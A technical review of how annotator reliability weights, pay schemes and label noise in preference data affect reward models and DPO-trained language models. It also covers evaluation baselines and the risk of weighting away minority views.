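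### Bonuses and gradual pay

Liu, Wang and colleagues study how to tie pay to the results of such checks. In their model, an annotator chooses an effort rate $\eta$, and more effort is more tiring. The company can't see the effort, only the results of $n$ checks. They compare the company's outcome with the ideal case where it observes effort perfectly and pays for it directly.

One contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough checks. The other raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed, which the paper calls a linear contract. The shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to

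$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for the bonus}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal I\,n}\ \text{ for linear pay},$$

where $\mathcal I$ (the Fisher information) measures how much each check reveals about effort. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by 75% under linear pay and by 56% under the bonus. The authors also prove that no other contract can improve on the linear rate, although one might have a smaller constant.

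A bonus for reaching a threshold costs the company more than linear pay because it makes an annotator's pay depend more on luck. Suppose an annotator gives the same answer on 90% of repeated pairs, and the company pays a 100-dollar bonus for at least 85 matches out of 100. The annotator has a 4% chance of missing the bonus through bad luck, and raising the match rate by one percentage point increases expected pay by about 3 dollars. Linear pay could offer the same incentive by paying about 3 dollars for each percentage point, with the fixed part adjusted to keep average pay equal. The standard deviation of pay would then be about 9 dollars per period, compared with 20 under the bonus. Annotators who dislike risk would want higher average pay to accept the larger variation.

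More checks reduce the problem more slowly than one might expect. They make the result more predictable, but they also narrow the range in which extra effort affects the chance of a bonus. Annotators who are safely above the threshold have little reason to try harder, so they settle a little above it, where they can still lose the bonus through bad luck. Earlier research shows that a threshold bonus would approach the ideal exponentially fast if annotators could choose only from a few fixed levels of effort. Linear pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks if annotators don't mind risk.

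These are mathematical results and simulations, not trials with annotators. They also assume the company knows how tiring the work is and how much its annotators dislike risk. In practice, a company would have to find the right rate by experiment, but paying gradually is a reasonable starting point.

### Pay that rewards the wrong behaviour

When pay depends on a check, annotators have a reason to pass it in the easiest way. Repeated comparisons can't detect someone who always picks the longer answer, because those choices are consistent. Pay that rises linearly with consistency would therefore be highest for an annotator who hadn't read the answers.

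Paying annotators for agreement with colleagues tempts them to report the label they expect others to choose. Suppose an annotator thinks the first answer is better but expects 70% of colleagues to choose the second. An honest label then has a 30% chance of matching a colleague's, compared with 70% for a dishonest one. Honesty lowers the annotator's expected pay in exactly the cases where their judgement would add new information. If everyone reasons this way, agreement rises while the labels become less informative.

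One repair is to subtract the agreement that would occur on unrelated pairs. Two people who always click on the left answer agree on every pair, but their labels on different pairs match just as often, so they earn nothing. The subtraction doesn't stop people from earning rewards by always picking the longer answer. If the answers are shown in random order, these people agree on every shared pair but on only half of unrelated ones, so they receive the maximum reward.

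Gold questions can keep annotators from earning a bonus by always picking the longer answer, if that answer is wrong on half of the questions. Someone who always picks it would then score 50%, the same as someone who guesses. A bonus for scores above 50% would pay neither of them on average if scores below 50% led to equal deductions. Since annotators won't accept deductions for bad luck, the company can instead average scores over several months to reduce the effect of luck. Where labels express taste or values, there are no correct answers to reward, so hourly pay with checks for random clicking is safer.

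## Testing what the weights change in the final model

Better annotator weights may barely change the final model's answers, which are all that users see. An apparent gain may also come from something other than finding good annotators, such as dropping difficult pairs. A developer therefore has to measure the weights' effect on the final model and compare that model with ones trained in simpler ways.

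### How a wrong label reaches the language model

At the best balance between high reward scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the probability of an answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a better answer and a worse one. In the running example, the final model would give the better answer this often:

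| Labels behind the reward model | Score gap | Better answer, $\beta=0.5$ | Better answer, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 2.20 | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| A and B, A's errors random | 0.60 | 77% | 92% |
| A and B, A always picks the longer answer (prompts where the shorter one is better) | −2.42 | 0.8% | 0.006% |

Random annotator errors shrink the gap between the scores of better and worse answers, so the model moves in the right direction but not as far. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes up for much of the lost movement. A habit shared by annotators reverses the gap on some prompts, and a weaker penalty then makes the worse answer even more likely. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is enough to improve on the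 starting model, even if its score gaps are the wrong size.

With a limited number of labels, random errors can also change the ranking, because chance matters more as the gap shrinks. A label's information is proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, so learning a small gap equally well takes 1.6 times as many labels at 10% noise as with no errors, 6 times as many at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Errors should therefore do little harm at first and much more as the noise rate rises.

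Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran simulations in which correcting for noise restored the size of a model's scores much better than their direction. They trained a simple model on labels from a known set of preferences, with some labels reversed, and measured the total error in what it learned and the angle between the learned and true preferences. With random reversals, rDPO, which corrects for one overall noise rate, cut the total error from 0.632 to 0.406 but left the angle at 0.383. When the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as they might if annotators judged by length, the angle was 0.591 with ordinary training and 0.592 with rDPO. The best correction method reduced it only to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for correct labels.

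### Adding noise on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much each level of noise harms performance. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, reversed a set share of them, and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

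Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The shape of this curve matches the arithmetic above.

The team tried three types of noise: random reversals, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from a reward model with random mistakes in its scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. None of them gave the simulated annotators a shared bias, so the experiment can't show that only the number of errors matters.

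Nishimori and colleagues found much smaller losses. They reversed labels in two existing datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained model's answers with reference answers. At 40% noise, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's data and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. Luo and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, but compared each model with one trained with DPO on the unreversed labels.

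| | Gao and colleagues | Nishimori and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | T5-Large, 770 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
| Labels before added noise | Choices of the reward model that later judges | Existing labels | Existing labels |
| Opponent | The starting model | A reference answer | DPO trained without added noise |
| Judge | Reward model | GPT-4o-mini | A different reward model |
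| DPO's loss | 20–30 points for each 10 points of noise above 40% | About 5 points at 40% noise | 15.5 points at 30% noise |

The choice of opponent probably explains much of the gap. A 50% win rate against the starting model means training achieved nothing, so the score reflects the whole benefit of the labels. But a capable model may often beat a reference answer before it has seen any preference labels. If, for example, the Llama model already won 75% of the time on Anthropic's data, clean labels added only 9.5 points and noise removed about half of that gain. The main results don't include the starting model's score, so the share of the gain that noise removed is unknown.

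In two experiments on UltraFeedback with 30% noise, DPO lost 3.3 points against the reference answers in one and 15.5 points against its cleanly trained counterpart in the other. The experiments also used different models and judges, but a small loss against a fixed opponent doesn't show that noise is harmless.

Errors already in the data are a less convincing explanation. If the judge disagreed with 37% of Anthropic's original labels, as often as the company's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers, reversing 40% of the labels at random would raise the noise rate from 37% to 47%. That increase falls near the steepest part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found, so one would expect a larger loss if existing errors were the only explanation.

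### Swapped choices and hidden damage

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had preferred it. The page didn't show the other answer or any A or B label that might have revealed the swap.

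The 50 participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. One person praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate even though it called Lucifer a planet. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

Some participants may have noticed the swaps but said nothing. About 40% showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards though they hadn't objected to any swap. The experiment suggests that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that an annotator meant the label. It doesn't imply that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen.

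In a separate experiment, Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two sizes of reward model on the altered data. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. But with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

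Pairwise accuracy counts how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher and ignores the size of the gap. If the true gap is 2, reversing 30% of the labels at random shrinks the gap the reward model learns to 0.63 without changing which answer is ahead. This alone isn't serious, because a weaker penalty can compensate.

More worryingly, the smaller model changed its ranking on 11% of test pairs when 10% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes could come from the randomness of training, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss them.

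The correlation between the scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). Random label errors can therefore leave a reward model more dependent on a bias it already has.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, which found that the type of noise made no difference. But errors on close pairs in that experiment made the labels closer to random, whereas Wu made every one of them wrong.

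To see how this affects answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so uniformly smaller score gaps can't affect it. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the noise increased and disappeared at 50%. The highest reward score still rose with the number of answers, as the maximum of a larger set normally will, so a rising reward score is no evidence that answers are improving.

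Pairwise accuracy reveals the worst case, falling to chance at 50% noise, but it hides the damage at 10% to 30%. Even in that range, Wu's own reward model, trained on the unreversed labels, scored the answers, so the test measured how far each model had moved from that reward model, not whether people would like the model's answers less.

### Tracing an effect to one annotator

The most direct way to measure an annotator's effect is to remove their labels, retrain the model and compare the results. In the running example, removing A from unweighted training would cut the information from the equivalent of 931 perfect labels to 640, while removing B would cut it to 576. B therefore contributes more information than A, despite having a tenth of A's influence on the loss.

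This method needs a new training run for every annotator, or several runs per annotator if random variation between runs is larger than one person's effect. It also misses shared habits. If ten people always pick the longer answer, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. The developer can test for this by removing people with similar voting patterns as a group.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the loss on a trusted validation set would change if one label counted slightly more:

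$$\mathcal I(i)= -\,\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on label $i$ fastest, and $\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{val}}$ is the same for the validation loss. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves, which affects how far the parameters would move if the label's weight changed. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the validation set. The sum of the results for all of one annotator's labels estimates the effect of slightly raising that annotator's weight.

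*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* tested how well influence functions find biased labels. The team took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. For each bias, they built a validation set in which the preferred answers were free of it. They then measured how often each method scored a biased label as more harmful than an unbiased one, where guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

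The method also found errors in the original labels. When people reviewed the 100 labels that the method scored as most harmful for length, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting all the flagged labels would discard many correct labels.

As few as 50 validation examples were enough to detect the biases, provided they resembled the training data. The detection score fell to 0.62 when the validation examples came from HelpSteer2 instead. A label that correctly prefers a longer answer may look harmful if the better answer is always short in the validation set.

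Another experiment simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who weighted qualities such as correctness and length differently. The experiment used influence scores based on Alice's 432 comparisons to adjust Bob's weights, and his agreement with Alice rose by about 16 percentage points. However, Bob was a formula that followed every correction, and both labellers used identical ratings of each quality. A real annotator might rate those qualities differently from the expert or ignore the advice.

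If training has reached the lowest possible loss, the influence scores of all the labels add up to zero, so when a developer totals them by person, some annotators can look harmful even in an excellent workforce. In the running example, A would look harmful because A's labels pull the score gap down, yet deleting them would lose nearly a third of the information. A bad score is a reason to inspect someone's labels or retrain without them, but not to dismiss the person.

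### Six models to compare

A fair test of annotator weights involves training six versions of the model on the same data. Comparing the weighted version with each alternative removes one possible explanation for the gain.

| Training run | What it shows if estimated weights do better | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every label equal | The whole method helps | Common |
| Equal total influence per annotator | Measuring quality adds something beyond limiting busy annotators | None in the experiments described here |
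| Ambiguous pairs removed | The gain isn't just from dropping difficult pairs | Partial tests |
| One global noise rate | Differences between annotators matter | Tests with artificial noise |
| Estimated weights | This is the method under test | RE-PO and RGPO |
| Same weights, shuffled among annotators | It matters who gets which weight | Tests with other kinds of weights |

Giving every annotator equal total influence does not require measuring their quality. In the running example, the best weights add information worth 285 perfect labels, and equal influence alone adds 52 of those. If the weighted model were compared only with the unweighted model, the whole gain would seem to come from measuring accuracy.

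The run without ambiguous pairs should drop as many pairs as the weighting method does. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* compared RGPO with a filter that removed the labels annotators were least confident about, which are not necessarily those on the pairs they disagreed on. Gao and colleagues showed that filtering alone can help a great deal. When errors were more common on close pairs, keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least 80% improved the model, even though this discarded more than half the data. The filter didn't help when labels were reversed at random. It used the scores of the reward model that defined the correct answers, so a filter used in practice would work less well.

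Comparing individual weights with a single global noise rate tests whether a developer needs to know which annotators make the errors or only how common errors are. rDPO, which corrects for a global rate, has had mixed results. Luo and colleagues gave it the true rate of 30%, and it won 40.0% of comparisons with the model trained on clean labels, compared with 34.5% for ordinary DPO. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true rate of 40%, and it scored 79.7% on Anthropic's data, compared with 79.6% for DPO, and did slightly worse than DPO on UltraFeedback. In both experiments, every label had the same chance of being wrong, so annotators did not differ in reliability. A test on real data should estimate the global rate from the same gold questions used to set the individual weights.

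Shuffling the weights is the most informative test, because it keeps the spread of weights but breaks their link with quality. RW-DPO, a method proposed by Luo and colleagues, shows why this test is necessary. It gives each label its own weight and lowers that weight when the model's own prediction strongly contradicts the label. With 10% to 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO won an average of 54.1% of comparisons with the model trained on clean labels, while a rival method, PLC-DPO, won 54.0%.

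Between 26% and 51% of RW-DPO's corrections fell on labels the researchers had reversed, about twice the rate expected by chance. PLC-DPO's corrections were no more accurate than chance, yet it produced an equally good model. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers added no noise. Much of their advantage may therefore come from making training gentler, and annotator weights could have the same effect without identifying any bad annotators.

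Researchers have run shuffled comparisons for other kinds of weights. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) weighted answers by human preference, then randomly reassigned the weights among answers to the same prompt. The real weights increased the model's preference for the answers people liked more than any of the 40 reassignments did (ten for each combination of model and dataset). In *GAW-PO* (2026), which weights pieces of text within an answer, random weights with the same average did worse than the real ones. Neither result shows that annotator weights would pass the same test. RE-PO gave some of MultiPref's 227 annotators low reliability even when it started from an assumed accuracy of 99%, but only a shuffled run could show whether it matters which annotators those are.

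When annotators give very different numbers of labels, shuffling their weights can change the total weight in training. If A and B swapped weights, the total would more than double. To avoid this, the developer should swap weights only among people with similar numbers of labels, then rescale them to the same average. One shuffle isn't enough, because the result may be due to chance. If the weights made no difference, the real ones would still beat all ten of ten shuffles about 9% of the time, and it takes 19 shuffles to bring this down to 5%. Training that many language models is expensive, so a developer could run most of the shuffles on a small reward model and repeat a few at full size.

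The six versions also need the same starting model, number of training steps and tuning effort. The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, needs particular care because wrong labels and low weights both weaken the training signal. In *GAW-PO*, ordinary DPO worked best with $\beta$ near 0.02 and quickly got worse at lower values, while the weighted method kept improving as $\beta$ fell. Comparing methods at a single value can therefore favour one by accident. The developer should tune $\beta$ separately for each version, using validation prompts that are not in the final test.

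### Choosing who judges the result

When a panel of experts writes the gold questions and the developer gives more weight to annotators who agree with the panel, the trained model will lean towards the panel's preferences. If the same experts then judge the model's answers and prefer them, this shows that the weighting taught the model their preferences, but not that anyone else would find the answers better. For example, a panel that prefers long answers would approve of a model that writes too much.

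The simplest protection is to divide the experts at random before the project starts. Half write the gold questions, and the other half judge the final answers without knowing which model wrote them. This prevents the model from winning by matching the habits of the individual experts who judge it, but the two halves may still share a professional bias. The developer should also have ordinary users and some of the annotators who received low weights judge the answers. If the experts prefer the weighted model and these groups don't, their preferences differ in a way that a single average would hide.

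Automatic judges can create the same circularity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose the better answers, and Nishimori and colleagues used the related GPT-4o-mini to judge models trained on those choices. Any preference the two models share would count as quality. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the same reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. This setup is reasonable for studying noise under controlled conditions, but it can't show whether people would prefer the answers.

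Results from the same automatic judge can differ depending on how a benchmark uses it. RGPO's largest gain in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16 points, but the same model gained only 7 points after adjustment for length and 2.4 points on Arena-Hard. A developer should use at least two judges from different companies, show the answers in random order, and report results separately for prompts where a short answer is better.

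The test also has to be large enough to detect a realistic gain. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Results also vary between training runs. At 30% noise, RW-DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. Many gains reported for weighting methods are only 2 to 5 points, so a developer should train each version several times and compare the versions' answers directly.

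## Checking whether the weights remove errors or minority views

A weighted model can outperform other models because the weights reduced the influence of careless annotators or of people whose views most judges don't share. Both groups disagree with the majority, so a score based on agreement can't distinguish them. The developer has to find out whose labels lost influence and whether those labels were wrong.

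### Eighty direct, twenty cautious

Suppose 100 annotators label the same pairs of answers. In most pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone picks it. In the rest, one answer gives direct advice and the other cautiously refers the user to a professional. Eighty annotators always prefer the direct answer, and the other twenty always prefer the cautious one. Nobody is careless, and everyone would give the same labels again.

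A consensus model such as Dawid and Skene's would rate the eighty as 100% accurate and count every contested pair as a mistake by the twenty. With weights of $2p-1$, their influence depends on how many pairs are contested:

| Share of pairs that are contested | Estimated accuracy of the twenty | Weight of each of their labels | Their share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
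| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 17% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Above 50% the weight turns negative, and each cautious choice counts as a vote for the direct answer.

At 30%, the reward model learns a gap of 2.30 in favour of the direct answer, compared with 1.39 under equal weights. If the starting model has no preference and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.5, equal weights already reduce the cautious answer from the minority's 20% share to 6% of the final model's answers, and the quality weights reduce it to 1%.

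Some rules change the weights more abruptly as the share of contested pairs grows. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system that updates each annotator's weight according to whether they agree with the weighted majority. Anyone who agrees more often than not ends up near the maximum weight. The twenty would keep almost all their influence if 30% of the pairs were contested, but would probably lose most of it at 60%, even if their views stayed the same. The rule is reasonable for its original task, because a product either belongs in a price category or doesn't.

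RGPO gives each pair a single label, so the cautious choices would never enter the loss. If the two groups had reliability scores of 1 and 0.7, each contested pair would train the model towards the direct answer with a weight of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* presents the lower weight on "ambiguous or controversial comparisons" as an advantage. The lower weight does reduce the majority's influence, but the loss still leaves out the minority's preference, as it would under a simple majority vote.

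### Searching two datasets for contradictions

Consistency looks like a fairer test, because the twenty never contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for people who gave different scores to nearly the same thing. In the first, PRISM, people score chatbots' answers. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and most of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

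Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector, then looked for prompts with similar vectors that the same person had rated. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
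| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56% | 37% |

For PRISM, the appendix also reports a count from a wider pool at the same threshold, in which 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. The median of 56% is much closer to that rate than to the 20% in the main text. The search matched prompts without requiring the answers to match. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, so in about half the cases someone had simply given different scores to different answers.

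The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The team judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that the other four differed in ways that ought to affect the score, such as how graphic a story was. On the three equivalent pairs, people's two ratings were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. These pairs account for about 80 of the 240 inconsistencies. The rest come from prompts that the team expected people to rate differently, so 29% is the better estimate of inconsistency. Some of the contradictions are still stark, such as one person's ratings of 100 for a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 for a reworded version of it.

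### Four reasons for a contradiction

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask the question better and interpret the rating cautiously |
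| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or the answer | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political opinion got 63 and 85 | Train on it, with methods that allow for different views |

The team selected only contradictory ratings, so the counts don't show how common each type is in PRISM. The sorting also depended on judgement. The team classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but it had used content type to decide what counted as one.

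The types need different remedies. Someone who scores a greeting at random may have firm views on politics, so it would be a mistake to give all of that person's labels a low weight.

### What happened when the inconsistent raters left

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so for a larger analysis Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of consistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

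$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the same person's ratings}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. The team then split the annotators at the median.

According to the appendix, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

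The other headline result is that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The team repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, not 18.6%. The appendix gives no denominator, so the published figure might come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or it might refer to a smaller set of prompts.

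Reversing even 11% of verdicts is important, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Almost any change in the annotator pool will move some borderline prompts across the cut-off. Verdicts from a random half of the annotators would have been a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report them. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or weighting by these scores would produce a better reward model.

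### Do strict raters only look consistent?

People who rate nearly everything as harmful may seem consistent because they run out of scale. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, work out how much ratings can vary on a bounded scale. From 0 to 100, with an average of $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed

$$s_{\max}=\sqrt{m(100-m)}.$$

The limit is 50 points when the average is 50, 14 when it is 98, and zero when it is 100.

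The inconsistency ratio partly allows for this, because if someone scores every prompt between 95 and 100, both the numerator and the denominator are small. But the ratio doesn't protect against a ceiling that affects only some themes. For example, a strict rater might score each prompt 40 points higher than a lenient rater does, up to the maximum of 100, across three serious themes and one mild one.

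| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in each serious theme | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Ratings in the mild theme | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Average inconsistency ratio | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The strict rater looks much more consistent, although neither person has contradicted themselves. Some of the link between consistency and strictness in PluriHarms (a correlation of −0.65) could therefore come from the scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* (2018), a psychology paper on self-reports, where the same problem arises, recommends a measure of variability that corrects for the average. A simple version divides the standard deviation by the maximum possible for that rater's average. In the serious themes, this gives 31% for the lenient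 rater and 29% for the strict one, so the difference almost disappears.

More seriously, the ratio counts real differences between prompts as inconsistency. A rater who accepts a novelist's question about poison but rejects a would-be poisoner's will have more varied ratings than one who rejects both. The lenient half of the PluriHarms annotators may have been careless or may have drawn finer distinctions, and finding out which would require having them rate the same prompts more than once.

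### ARTICLE and the reply from self-consistency

*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect unusual views. In its hypothetical example, annotators from two countries at war say which side is winning. If most annotators come from one country, outlier detection will remove those from the other. ARTICLE instead checks whether each person's labels follow a pattern.

ARTICLE gives a language model, Mistral-7B, ten of an annotator's labels as examples and has it predict the rest. If the F1 score for these predictions is below a threshold (0.45 in the main comparisons), ARTICLE removes the annotator. It then combines the remaining annotators' labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

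On two datasets of offensive comments, the team compared this method with CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by how much they agree with others. The table shows how well Mistral-7B predicted each group's combined labels after each method removed annotators.

| Group | Toxicity Ratings: CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings: ARTICLE | VOICED: CrowdTruth | VOICED: ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
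| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

The test is circular because ARTICLE removes the people whose labels Mistral-7B predicts poorly, and then the same model predicts the remaining labels better. Other language models flagged many of the same people. When each model marked the half of the annotators it predicted least well, the number marked by both of any two models was 0.60 to 0.68 of the number marked by either, compared with about 0.33 for random halves. But language models trained on similar text may all predict the same views poorly.

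A model needs more examples to learn a rare opinion than a common one, which matters for the minorities ARTICLE is meant to protect. ARTICLE kept about 70% of annotators in one dataset and 55% in the other, and generally kept a larger share of Democrats than of other political groups. This could mean that Democrats labelled more consistently, or that Mistral-7B was already better at predicting their views. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that model bias could affect the scores and that ARTICLE cannot robustly distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

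Ten labels may also be too few. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. The classifier was right 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Explanations reveal writing habits that a bare preference label doesn't, so preference labels would probably need even larger samples.

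In the example of the eighty and the twenty, ARTICLE would probably work well, because "always prefers the cautious answer" is an easy pattern to learn. But annotator A would also pass, because "always picks the longer answer" is just as easy to learn, and so would someone who consistently misunderstands the question.

In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge the harmfulness of AI-generated images and analysed 5,372 of their comments. Many annotators cited distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch with the prompt as part of the harm. These judgments are hard to classify. A developer looking for violent or sexual images might call them misreadings, but Wang, Díaz and colleagues consider them a legitimate concern that standard safety categories leave out. A person who marks every distorted face as harmful would get an excellent consistency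 score whether the judgment is a misreading or a legitimate concern, and only their comments would reveal the reason for it.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such differences in interpretation by interviewing 10 to 20 annotators and running statistical tests for questions that different groups understand differently. They estimate that a full programme of this kind adds 50% or more to the cost of ordinary annotation, so most developers will reserve it for important datasets.

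### Separate weights for separate topics

A developer can avoid much of the damage by measuring accuracy only on pairs that have a correct answer. In the example, all 100 annotators are right on every uncontested pair, so weights based on those pairs would be equal, and the twenty would keep their 20% share on the contested ones. A developer can also use this approach to give annotators a separate weight for each topic.

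The PluriHarms analysis gives some support for looking at topics. In a statistical model of the inconsistency ratio, the variance between themes was 0.036, while the variance between annotators was only 0.008. Nearly everyone evidently gives scattered ratings on some themes. That is a reason to rewrite the question or collect more labels on those themes rather than penalize individual annotators.

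Topic weights require more gold questions to estimate. Five topics would take 175 at about 35 per topic, which is more than a sixth of annotator B's 1,000 labels. Shrinking each topic's estimate towards the person's overall accuracy reduces the number needed, but it also hides some of the differences between topics the developer wanted to find.

### Fixed shares for groups

Another option is to fix each group's share of the total weight and let accuracy affect only how the group divides it. If group $g$ should have a share $S_g$, and annotator $a$ in that group has an ordinary weight $w_a$, the new weight is

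$$\tilde w_a = S_g\,\frac{w_a}{\sum_{b\in g} n_b w_b},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of labels from annotator $b$. The twenty would keep 20% of the influence however low their estimated accuracy fell, and a careless member of the group would still lose influence to a careful one.

The method can greatly reduce the effective sample size when a group is small. If a group gave 2% of the labels but should have 20% of the influence, each of its labels would count about 12 times as much as any other label, and the effective sample size would fall to 38% of the number of labels. Recruiting more people from the group is better than relying so heavily on a few.

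Somebody also has to choose the groups, and demographic categories predict opinions poorly. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Two people of the same age, sex and party may well be on opposite sides of the direct–cautious split.

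Measuring accuracy within a group also requires a suitable standard. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for minority populations, but it gives a label less weight the further a global reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. This may remove some mistakes, but it also gives the least weight to the labels on which the minority differs most from everyone else, which are the main reason to train a separate model.

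### Models that hold several preferences

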